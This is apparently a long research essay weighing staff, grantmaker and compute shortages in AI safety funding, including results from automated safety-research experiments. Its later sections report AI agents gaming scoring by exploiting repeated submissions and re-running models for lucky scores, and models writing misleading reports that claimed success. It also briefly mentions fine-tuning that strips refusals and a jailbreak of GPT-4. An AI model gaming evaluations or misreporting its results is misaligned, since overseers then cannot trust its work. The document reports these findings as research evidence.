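In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. They worked at frontier labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose these organizations based on its own knowledge of the field. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on policy jobs are weaker.

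Technical organisations told Teichman that they lacked senior people to supervise others. Even when an organisation has the money to hire, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Some large organisations did have room for more staff, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

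Interviewees said the hardest skill to find or teach was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. A team without it could spend a large compute budget on an experiment that wasn't worth running. Interviewees also said that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

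*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, also concludes that senior researchers are scarce. It forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If 1,000 of them looked for jobs in outside groups and one senior researcher could supervise four, the field would need 250 more supervisors in a single year, a shortage that more compute would not fix.

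The same review warns that much of its evidence comes from a few organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. These two aren't independent, because Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS. Still, MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it has little to gain from telling donors that the field can't absorb them. This finding is therefore more believable than if MATS had reported a shortage of juniors.

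This shortage may be easier to relieve than it sounds. According to the review, research managers are especially hard to find, but a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Some people aiming for research careers could do more good by managing other researchers, and a group that hired a manager might free its senior scientists to supervise more experiments.

### Strong proposals

The best-known account of a lack of good projects comes from Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Some time before the funder's 2025 call for proposals, he wrote that when the team tried to find out which opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent grants were ready to fund. He offered this as a qualification to his main point, which was that the team had made too few grants over the previous year or two because it had too few grantmakers.

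Later grantmaking suggests that the number of good proposals wasn't fixed. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was heading for more than $140 million in 2025. The team's headcount tripled over the year, roughly in line with its grantmaking, and the team thinks its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If it had already been funding nearly every strong proposal, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse. However, the team was judging its own grants, and the results of most safety research take longer than a year to assess.

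Mendel, a grantmaker on the team, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes calls for proposals that describe the research Coefficient Giving wants, pitches safety topics to promising researchers and steers applicants towards more ambitious plans. Proposals can therefore be scarce partly because too few people do this work.

UK AISI's Alignment Project apparently ran out of money before it ran out of good proposals, the opposite of the problem Favaloro described. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications but 59% of the shortlist. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money increased the number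 of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the programme could fund in that round. However, OpenAI had an interest in presenting its gift as useful, and AISI may have set a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. The programme also looked well beyond the usual safety groups, to economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

Coefficient Giving lacks proposals from teams able to carry them out, though nobody seems to think the field is short of ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from late 2025, says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries, better tracking of AI incidents, software to protect models from theft, and technology for verifying international treaties on AI.

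Few of those projects would need much compute. Even if a funder is right that nobody is applying to build an incident database, that is very little evidence about whether a team that pretrains language models has enough chips.

### Founders and generalists

In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a public call for people to start new safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". The programme uses talent scouts and pays for successful referrals. Grants range from $200,000, to test an idea, to more than $200 million, for organisations ready to grow.

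Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the programme calls talent "the most important constraint to impact". This is the plainest ranking by a major funder, but it appears in an answer about whether founders may pay competitive salaries. The funder was explaining why it is willing to pay well, and didn't compare the value of another researcher with that of another thousand GPU-hours.

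The speed of some recent grants suggests that Coefficient Giving has more money than founders it trusts. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, waited six weeks for $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

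Both men were already distinguished researchers, so their cases don't show how many less famous founders are available. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes, and no solid evidence, that the field has too few founders. Its author knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had published evidence of a shortage. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Incubators and funders look for credibility, which people in AI safety usually earn through research, so someone who would run an organisation well but has published nothing may never be considered.

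In spring 2026, some people who run training programmes for the field argued that it was gaining less from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10%. They thought the main limit had become a shortage of generalists, who manage projects, recruit staff and run organisations. They estimated that about 20 research fellowships would produce at least 2,000 fellows that year, while about seven programmes for other roles would produce around 300. They also reported that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people apply.

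They based this on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 organisation leaders. They were also launching a residency for generalists at the time. But the pattern they describe is plausible, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports similar complaints about operations and fieldbuilding jobs.

Even if they are right, smaller returns from extra researchers don't show which other input is missing. In the fixed-recipe example, an eleventh researcher would add nothing whether the group was short of mentors or GPU-hours. One project the same people suggested for their residents was a shared fund for independent safety researchers' compute. A lack of people to organise such funds can therefore leave researchers short of chips that donors might be willing to pay for.

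### Grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, argued for more grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026). He expected Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

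The $1 billion was a rough figure in the spring. In a notice for the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving (2026) applied it to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. By the funder's later update, AI grants alone were on course to exceed $1 billion, and biosecurity had separately received more than $150 million.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work full time. If they distributed a billion dollars between them, each would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His own experience is better evidence because he explains what went wrong. During two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that probably deserved funding rejected or stuck in a queue, mostly because no one had time to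 assess them properly. However, he gave no count of these cases, and he was writing to attract people to the job.

Part of the pressure comes from grantmakers spending less of their time on applications and increasingly identifying an organisation that ought to exist, finding someone to lead it and persuading that person to take the money. Muehlhauser says this active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals to make room for it. The funder is also training its own recruits through MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which offers fellowships for people to work as junior grantmakers on the funder's technical team.

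### Critics of the grantmaker shortage

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that five organisations could each use another $10 million: METR, Apollo Research, MATS, the research nonprofit Palisade and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes worked. The fund hires people for a month or two to look into applicants, then gives away millions based on what they find. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

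Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave reasons why a good one might still want money. It might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, be waiting in its queue, be trying to depend on it less, or have needs that grew soon after its last grant. Another commenter, Julia Wise, said Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while his new hires would mostly develop strategy and create organisations.

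His reply answers part of the objection but narrows the original claim. If most of the new grantmakers will create organisations, the shortage of grantmakers mainly delays organisations that don't exist yet. An established group with a good record shouldn't need months of investigation before it gets a larger budget, although Muehlhauser says some do wait because his staff can't review every grantee every few months.

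Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the shortage with arithmetic. He assumed that about 1,400 people worked full time on AI safety and that there were about 50 grantmakers:

1,400 ÷ 50 = 28 workers per grantmaker

If an average organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations. Abramovitch thought one grantmaker could handle many more, especially since many grants are renewals and many safety workers are at labs or in government and need no grant.

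A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use. The grantmaker suggested counting the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, and said that much of a grantmaker's time goes into finding such people or advising grantees on plans and hiring. Abramovitch was unconvinced and answered that if there is more money than good places to spend it, perhaps some grantmakers should do safety work themselves.

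No ratio is enough to decide between them, because the answer depends on how much good research one more grantmaker would produce. The technical team's growth in 2025 is the nearest thing to a test, and it supports hiring. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, pointed out that when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, extra grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects that wouldn't otherwise exist. He wanted far more evidence that they can. Hazell admits that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to take much of the record on trust.

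Rejected applicants had a more personal reason to doubt that people were scarce. In May, Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. But according to a rejection email that one applicant posted in June, it received more than 1,500 applications. It was hiring for ten or more posts across five teams, so it may have had around 150 applicants for each. Several commenters concluded that there was no shortage, or that the funder cared more about being selective than about spending its money.

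Counting applicants doesn't show how many could do the job. Mendel says the technical team wants people who could succeed in research, most of whom would rather stay there. When he was hired, he was the last candidate still under consideration. But Coefficient Giving sets its own hiring standard, and Mendel concedes that it may be making the wrong trade-off. Muehlhauser defends the standard by saying that managers' time is scarce too, which prompted the suggestion that he hire more managers.

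The funder can also do more with the staff it has. According to its later update, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and investigations have become shorter. A funder can ease a shortage of grantmakers within months by changing its rules, while training a researcher who can supervise others takes years.

### Do these shortages make compute less important?

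Most of this evidence comes from people who weren't asked about compute. Teichman's report for MATS Research mentions compute only as a training aid, through shared clusters where fellows could practise working on large codebases. Muehlhauser and Hazell compare the scarcity of grantmakers with that of money and ideas, but not with that of compute. The Georgetown survey did make researchers choose between staff and compute, but probably few of its respondents were safety specialists.

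Funders also hear mainly about projects that applicants expect them to fund. Suppose that 50 capable teams would each like to run a $3 million training experiment, but only five think a funder would seriously consider it and apply. The funder sees demand for $15 million of compute when the teams want $150 million. The other 45 teams propose something cheaper, so they appear to the funder to need little compute.

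Applicants have some reason to be cautious. *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a question posted on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with each dollar, asked what kind of discovery would justify $50,000 of compute. The poster supported AI safety but worried about the sums under discussion, and compared them with what a charity such as those GiveWell recommends could do with the money. But $50,000 would pay for only about one of the pretraining runs priced earlier.

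In Mendel's favourite success story, an applicant first asked for far less than he could use. Jason Gross wanted $10,000 for the compute to run one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start an ambitious project in software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave as intended. They founded a company called Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The story is weak evidence for a shortage of compute, because Mendel's contribution was money for a whole organisation and the encouragement to build it.

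Funders may also misjudge the proposals they receive. One critic, who had three calls with Coefficient Giving after criticising it publicly, commented under Mendel's post that most of its grantmakers lacked a technical understanding of the hardest alignment problems. The critic thought this was hard to correct because most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, which makes it hard to speak frankly. If the critic is right, grantmakers who report few excellent proposals may be failing to recognise some of them. The critic had a list of about ten preferred grantmakers, so this was also a disagreement about which research is promising.

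The shortage of grantmakers does not directly affect whether funded groups have enough compute. If Coefficient Giving hired 20 more grantmakers tomorrow, money would reach more groups sooner, but some would then be limited by a shortage of mentors and others by a shortage of GPU-hours.

Of these shortages, only a lack of mentoring is a direct reason not to provide more compute, and only in some groups. A nonprofit staffed mostly by new graduates may have nobody who can tell them which experiments to run, so extra chips would mostly lead to more bad experiments. But a scarcity of senior researchers elsewhere in the field is no reason to give less compute to a team that can already run demanding experiments, like the one that ran the pretraining study.

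### Funders who address compute directly

Coefficient Giving's grants suggest that it sees people and compute as needs to fund together. When it urges strong grantees to think bigger, it mentions larger compute budgets and higher salaries in the same sentence. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". To receive nearly a third of the grant, Resolution therefore has to show that it can find the staff and use the computing power.

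Resolution, the funder's biggest bet on alignment research, plans to spend heavily on tokens for AI systems that help with theoretical work and to rent GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It rules out large training runs and isn't trying to match the labs' computing power.

UK AISI says its Alignment Project pays for people, time, collaboration and compute to remove barriers that have held alignment research back, but it doesn't say which of the four matters most. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and some can also get access to compute. Offering compute to only some projects suits a programme that funds economists as well as machine-learning researchers, since many of the economists may not need it.

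Foresight Institute's *Local Compute*, a call for proposals, goes furthest in preferring compute to staff. It asks for "AI-first" projects that use compute to automate their work "instead of large team budgets", and favours those that can show concrete results within one to three years. It still gives priority to strong teams with proven expertise. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, which someone at Apollo Research wrote in a personal capacity, asks funders to support work that could usefully spend more than $100 million on compute or model calls. Apollo could be among the groups to benefit from such grants. Both positions depend on AI systems being able to do much of the research.

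*Just Compute* proposes a new nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and share them among academics and nonprofits. The first objection was that researchers should prefer cash. The proposer replied that a specialised organisation would be efficient to run and easy to explain to donors, but accepted that operating a data centre was probably too much trouble. This reply does more to show that the plan would help raise money than that researchers lack compute. The proposer also said that most major donors have neither the time nor the expertise to judge research and would rather leave that to someone else. But the nonprofit would then have to judge the research, so it would need people with much the same skills as grantmakers, who are already hard to find.

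## What have programmes that give researchers compute achieved?

A few programmes give compute to researchers outside the large companies. If outsiders mainly lack compute, these programmes should have led to research that would not otherwise exist. The most direct evidence comes from CAIS, which opened its free cluster to safety researchers in February 2023.

### The CAIS cluster

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reported that by November 2023 the cluster had around 200 users on 63 projects, who had produced 32 papers. A year later, *AISN #45* (2024) put the totals at around 350 researchers and 109 papers, with more than 4,000 citations.

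The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster now has 80 A100s. An earlier version had 256, and CAIS still had to limit who could use it. The application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was meant mainly for professors because capacity was limited, and it later closed to new applicants. At one stage CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

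Under the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, researchers on approved projects can use as many GPU-hours as they can get for one or two four-month periods. Lead researchers must report on their progress in February, June and October, just after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. CAIS considers a team's earlier output when deciding whether to extend access. It doesn't allow work that makes models more capable in general, even if it also makes them safer.

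The scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and jobs need special permission to run for more than 48 hours. A job using all 80 chips for 48 hours would get about 1,200 H100-hours of computing. One pretraining run in Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100-hours, so it would need 17 such jobs in a row. The cluster therefore suits fine-tuning and interpretability much better than pretraining, and a funder can't learn much from its record about large training experiments, where the case for compute is strongest.

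CAIS doesn't appear to publish how much of the time its chips are in use. It warns that reserving GPUs may be impossible in the weeks before conference deadlines, but the cluster could be half empty in other weeks. If so, renting extra chips for a few weeks a year would be cheaper than buying a larger cluster.

Some of the cluster's GPUs also sat idle for a time during training because the old storage system could not deliver data to them fast enough, according to WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud*. WEKA sold CAIS the replacement, so it had reason to exaggerate the problem. But if the account is right, the new storage system gave researchers more usable compute without any new GPUs.

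### Would researchers have written the papers anyway?

CAIS surveyed the users of its cluster. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without it, and the other 30% said it had sped up their work considerably. CAIS did not give the number of replies, and users who wanted to keep their free access had a reason to praise the cluster. Some of the 70% may also have been able to do a smaller version of their project without it.

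Some of the papers probably needed little help. One that CAIS lists showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The researchers could presumably have found that much elsewhere, though they may have spent more on experiments that failed. Another paper proposed ways to detect Android malware, which is useful but not closely related to the usual concerns of AI safety. In a tally of papers, it counts as much as the paper on the well-known attack that got past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other chatbots.

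A rough calculation shows how much the cluster's effect depends on what users would have done without it. The 256 A100s were equivalent to about 80 H100s, which supply 700,000 GPU-hours a year, worth $1.75 million at $2.50 an hour. CAIS counted 77 new papers in 2024, so even if the chips ran constantly, the average paper used about $23,000 of compute. That is less than a third of the cost of one researcher for six months, and most of these papers had several authors.

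The same $1.75 million would have paid for almost 12 researchers at $150,000 each. If each had finished two papers in the year using compute they already had, they would have written about 24. To match that, at least 24 of the cluster's 77 papers must be ones that would not have been written without it, or it must have improved the others by an equivalent amount.

If the survey result holds for papers, 70% of the 77, or 54, would not have existed in their current form. If the work done instead would have been half as valuable, the cluster added the equivalent of 27 papers, slightly more than the 12 researchers would have produced. If it would have been 90% as valuable, the cluster added about five. This estimate leaves out the time that the other users saved, and the rate of two papers a year per researcher is a guess. But CAIS's figures are consistent with the cluster being either slightly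 better value than spending the money on salaries or much worse.

### Why a queue proves little

Research groups have reason to apply for free compute whether or not their work is worth what the funder spends, so a long queue, the evidence that supporters of these programmes can most easily produce, doesn't show that a programme is good value. Suppose 100 groups each apply for $50,000 of compute. If each would use it for research worth $80,000, the programme spends $5 million and gets $8 million of research. If each would use it for research worth $10,000, the programme gets only $1 million of research for the same spending. The funder sees the same queue in both cases.

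The United States was still discussing plans for a National AI Research Resource when Gelles and colleagues ran their survey. The resource has since become a pilot. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or about 360 a year. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre that will run a permanent version.

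UCR Research Computing's guide for researchers, *KB008*, describes two ways to join the pilot. Start-up projects last up to three months, and reviewers decide on them in about two weeks. Full research projects usually last a year and go through ordinary peer review. The pilot offers access to chips and credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies also give some credits directly to researchers.

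Allen and Taufer count the teams that received support but not those that applied, so their figures don't give a success rate. Even a low rate would have to be compared with the rates for other research support before it could show that compute was especially scarce. The NSF funded 19% of the grant proposals it received in the 2025 financial year, down from 26% the year before. If the pilot had turned down 70% of its applicants, researchers would still have found it easier to get compute from the pilot than a grant from the NSF.

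The success rate would also leave out people who never applied. Allen and Taufer note that proposals take time to prepare, and that researchers at universities with fewer support staff have to do more of the work themselves. On the national computing systems before the pilot, universities in the top category for research activity had about 71% of the users between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These universities do a large share of American research, so they would probably have the largest share of users and computing time under any rules. Still, the figures are consistent with the suggestion by Gelles and colleagues that compute offered to everyone goes mainly to those who already use a lot.

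The pilot supports teaching and all kinds of AI research, so we can learn little about safety researchers in particular from its 900 recipients. It does show that a government can distribute compute to hundreds of groups a year, which CAIS has never tried to do.

One biology programme is designed for large users. In 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, invited American nonprofits and universities to apply for time on its GPU cluster, but offered no cash. The smallest request it would consider was 96 GPUs, more than the whole CAIS cluster has today. This minimum attracts projects that need many GPUs and keeps out groups that merely find free chips convenient, but it also keeps out groups without the engineers to manage 96 GPUs. No similar programme for AI safety seems to exist, though Nvidia's new pledge is large enough to support one.

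### Nvidia's pledge

Nvidia announced on 14 October 2026 that it would give British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years. The aim is to "support agentic safety and security research across the UK", according to the company's press release, quoted in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026). The work is to cover the security of open models as well as AI agents.

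Most of the compute is for the wider British research community, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). The rest will go to Imperial College London and two new laboratories. Oxford leads BOLD, which studies systems that keep learning and adapting, and University College London leads SOFAIR, which designs open AI architectures. Neither laboratory works only on safety. The two laboratories already had up to £60 million of public money over six years, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), so they can pay people to use the chips.

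At the announcement, Nvidia had not settled the technical design, the commercial terms or which cloud companies would supply the compute, and it did not disclose how much each institution would get. Press reports don't name anyone who will choose among researchers elsewhere in the country. A week later, Imperial had still not said which projects or departments would benefit.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons for the gift. The programme includes work with OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia technologies, and researchers who build their experiments on Nvidia's systems may keep using them. That doesn't make the compute less useful, but a project that suits Nvidia's products may not be the one a safety funder would have picked.

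Whether British researchers can use $50 million a year depends on what they do with it. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, the number needed is:

researchers = $50,000,000 ÷ ($150,000 × ratio of compute cost to labour cost)

The table applies the ratios worked out earlier for different kinds of research.

| If all the compute went to | Compute ÷ labour | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attacks | 0.06 | 5,600 |
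| Agent evaluations, each run once | 0.5 | 670 |
| Pretraining comparisons | 2 | 170 |
| Reinforcement learning at R1-Zero's scale | 40 | 8 |

The last two figures are too low, because large training projects need bigger teams. At the ratio of 4 for a five-person reinforcement-learning team, the number needed rises to about 80. The first figure is several times the 1,400 people that Abramovitch assumed were working on AI safety worldwide. If British groups keep running mostly small experiments, they will leave most of the compute unused. To use it well, they would need to shift towards evaluations and training, and some would have to hire engineers first.

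This makes the pledge an unusually good test of the funders' argument. If much of the compute is still unclaimed after two years, a shortage of people or projects will be a likely explanation. Slow approval or awkward terms, such as the side charges on Google's free chips, could also be the cause.

Heavy use would be harder to interpret, because a group with free compute can always run more repeats, try more settings or leave an AI agent working overnight. Doing so would be sensible even if the group learned very little from each extra run.

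### What a fair comparison would take

None of these programmes appears to have compared its users with similar researchers who did not receive its compute. Comparing users with all other researchers would overstate a programme's effect. CAIS, for example, has favoured professors and teams that already publish, who would write more papers than average even without its cluster.

A better comparison would use applicants close to the cutoff. If reviewers score proposals out of 100 and accept those above 70, the projects that scored 69 and 71 are probably about equally good, so a large difference in what they produce is probably due to the compute. A lottery would be better still. Reviewers could reject the weak proposals, accept the few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest.

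The number of projects limits what such a study could detect. With n projects in each group, and s for the standard deviation in papers per project (a measure of how much projects differ), the smallest average difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Suppose projects average one paper a year, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If CAIS had split its 63 projects of 2023 into two groups, the smallest difference it could have detected would have been about 0.85 papers per project, which would mean that compute nearly doubled output. A study that split 900 applicants to the American pilot equally could detect a difference as small as about 0.22. Paper counts would not show whether a team had swapped a minor project for an important one, so the study would also need blind ratings of quality.

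CAIS could learn more cheaply what its cluster achieved by asking what former users did after it shrank by 69%, from 256 chips to 80. If they continued similar work with chips from elsewhere, the cluster was mainly saving them money. If they dropped their larger experiments or moved to other subjects, it was making research possible. The reason for the cut also matters. If CAIS gave up chips because fewer people wanted them, the users who left may have had little need of them.

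Nvidia's programme could produce better evidence, because its organisers can still set selection rules that allow a comparison between applicants who receive compute and those who don't. They could allocate part of each year's compute by lottery and follow the losing applicants as closely as the winners. Nvidia is offering no money, but another funder could give some of the losing applicants cash grants worth as much as the compute, to see whether they spend the money on compute.

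## Does AI that can do research make compute the main limit?

As long as people do the research, the number of researchers in British groups affects how much of Nvidia's compute they can use. But AI agents can now write the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the results. A group that is short of junior researchers can therefore use its compute budget to pay for model calls that do their work, as well as for experiments.

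In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each AI agent used about $4 an hour in model calls. The project in the fixed-recipe example needs half a researcher-year, which costs $75,000, and 5,000 GPU-hours, which cost $12,500. If agents could do the researcher's share in the same 1,000 or so hours, their labour would cost about $4,000. Leaving out the mentor, the cost of the project would fall from $87,500 to about $16,500. Compute, including the model calls, would then make up all of the cost instead of 14%.

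### How agents change the marginal-return test

The earlier test compared a dollar of compute with a dollar of salary. A group that can use agents has to compare spending on people, agents and experiments. Let *a* be the labour a dollar buys from agents, relative to what it buys in salary. The value of *a* depends on the quality of the agents' work as well as its price. If four hours of an agent's work are worth one hour of a person's, the prices in Chen and colleagues give an *a* of about 9. For any task where *a* is above 1, the group should use agents rather than people.

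It then has to divide its money between agents and experiments. In the production function used earlier, the best division is:

agent spending ÷ experiment spending = a^(σ − 1) × [(1 − α)/α]^σ

The table shows the share of the budget that should go to experiments, again with ρ at −0.4.

| Weight on experiments (α) | Agents cost the same as people | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
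| 0.5 | 50% | 66% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 29% | 44% |

If labour and compute are complements, a larger share of the money should go to experiments when labour gets cheaper, because each experiment then costs little to design and run apart from its GPU-hours. The formula also assumes that agents can replace people at every task, which is not yet true.

### Automated safety research so far

In at least two published projects, AI agents carried out safety research from idea to result. Both projects came at least partly out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

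In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

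The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in compute and model calls, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour would cost $16,800 before any compute. The agents cost about as much as the people but achieved far more.

The 0.97 probably overstates the result. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this to pick lucky runs and to work out some of the correct test answers. When the team applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding problems, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. The team also tried another method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

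In August, Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one H200, and saw the resulting model's scores on public benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

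For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents re-running the same model to get a higher score by chance.

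This kind of research is cheap. The agents' model calls cost at most $960 for each fault. Training costs less than $200 for 150 half-hour attempts at $2.50 an hour. Evaluation would add to the cost, but most outside groups could still afford the total. For now, this kind of work gives little support to the claim that compute is the main limit.

### Can agents handle open-ended research?

Both projects gave the agents a score to improve. Much safety research has no such score, and agents have done far worse without one.

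In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate GPU credits to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

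More compute would not have fixed either paper. In each run, the agents used less than half of their model credits, although the instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They proposed sensible ideas but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets, and they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Still, this evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

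In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $7,500. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models wrote misleading reports that implied success, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

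Anthropic's account of its own work is more favourable. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company benefits from looking advanced. The estimate may also be consistent with the failures above, since a lab's R&D includes a lot of engineering and Anthropic's staff can correct agents' mistakes. An outside group would probably get more from agents that its researchers supervise than from agents working alone.

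Epoch AI has also tried automating its own work, which is more typical of a small research nonprofit than inventing training methods. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. In an earlier attempt by one of its researchers, AI had failed every task. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a person to find and fix the rest.

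### When labour is cheap and experiments are not

If agents do become good enough to replace most junior researchers, groups would have many more ideas to test, and each test would still need chips.

In July, METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers compete publicly. Experiments accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had constant use of four H100 servers and ran many experiments, but cheap labour could still lead to a large GPU bill. Demand for experiments has also risen at OpenAI, where the number per active experimenter reached a record in August as staff used coding agents more and had more compute, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

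The cost of a search depends heavily on what the agents have to test. Training for Chen and colleagues' 150 attempts cost under $200 in total because each took half an hour on one chip. If each attempt instead required a $5,000 run, like those that add documents late in pretraining, the search would cost $750,000. With reinforcement learning at R1-Zero's scale, it would cost $37.5 million. Running the agents might still cost only about $1,000, though longer training runs would raise that too. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so finding a fix could take many long runs.

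Economists have debated the same problem at the labs, asking whether AI that does research could speed up AI progress without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if agents can do only part of the research, compute spent on running them loses value when it grows much faster than the supply of human labour. A shortage of compute for experiments can hold back progress in the same way.

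*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well labour can replace compute in AI research, and got opposite results from two models. In the first, labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its elasticity of substitution is close to zero, as in the fixed recipe, so extra labour would add almost nothing without extra compute. The data are thin, but the comparison shows that the answer depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

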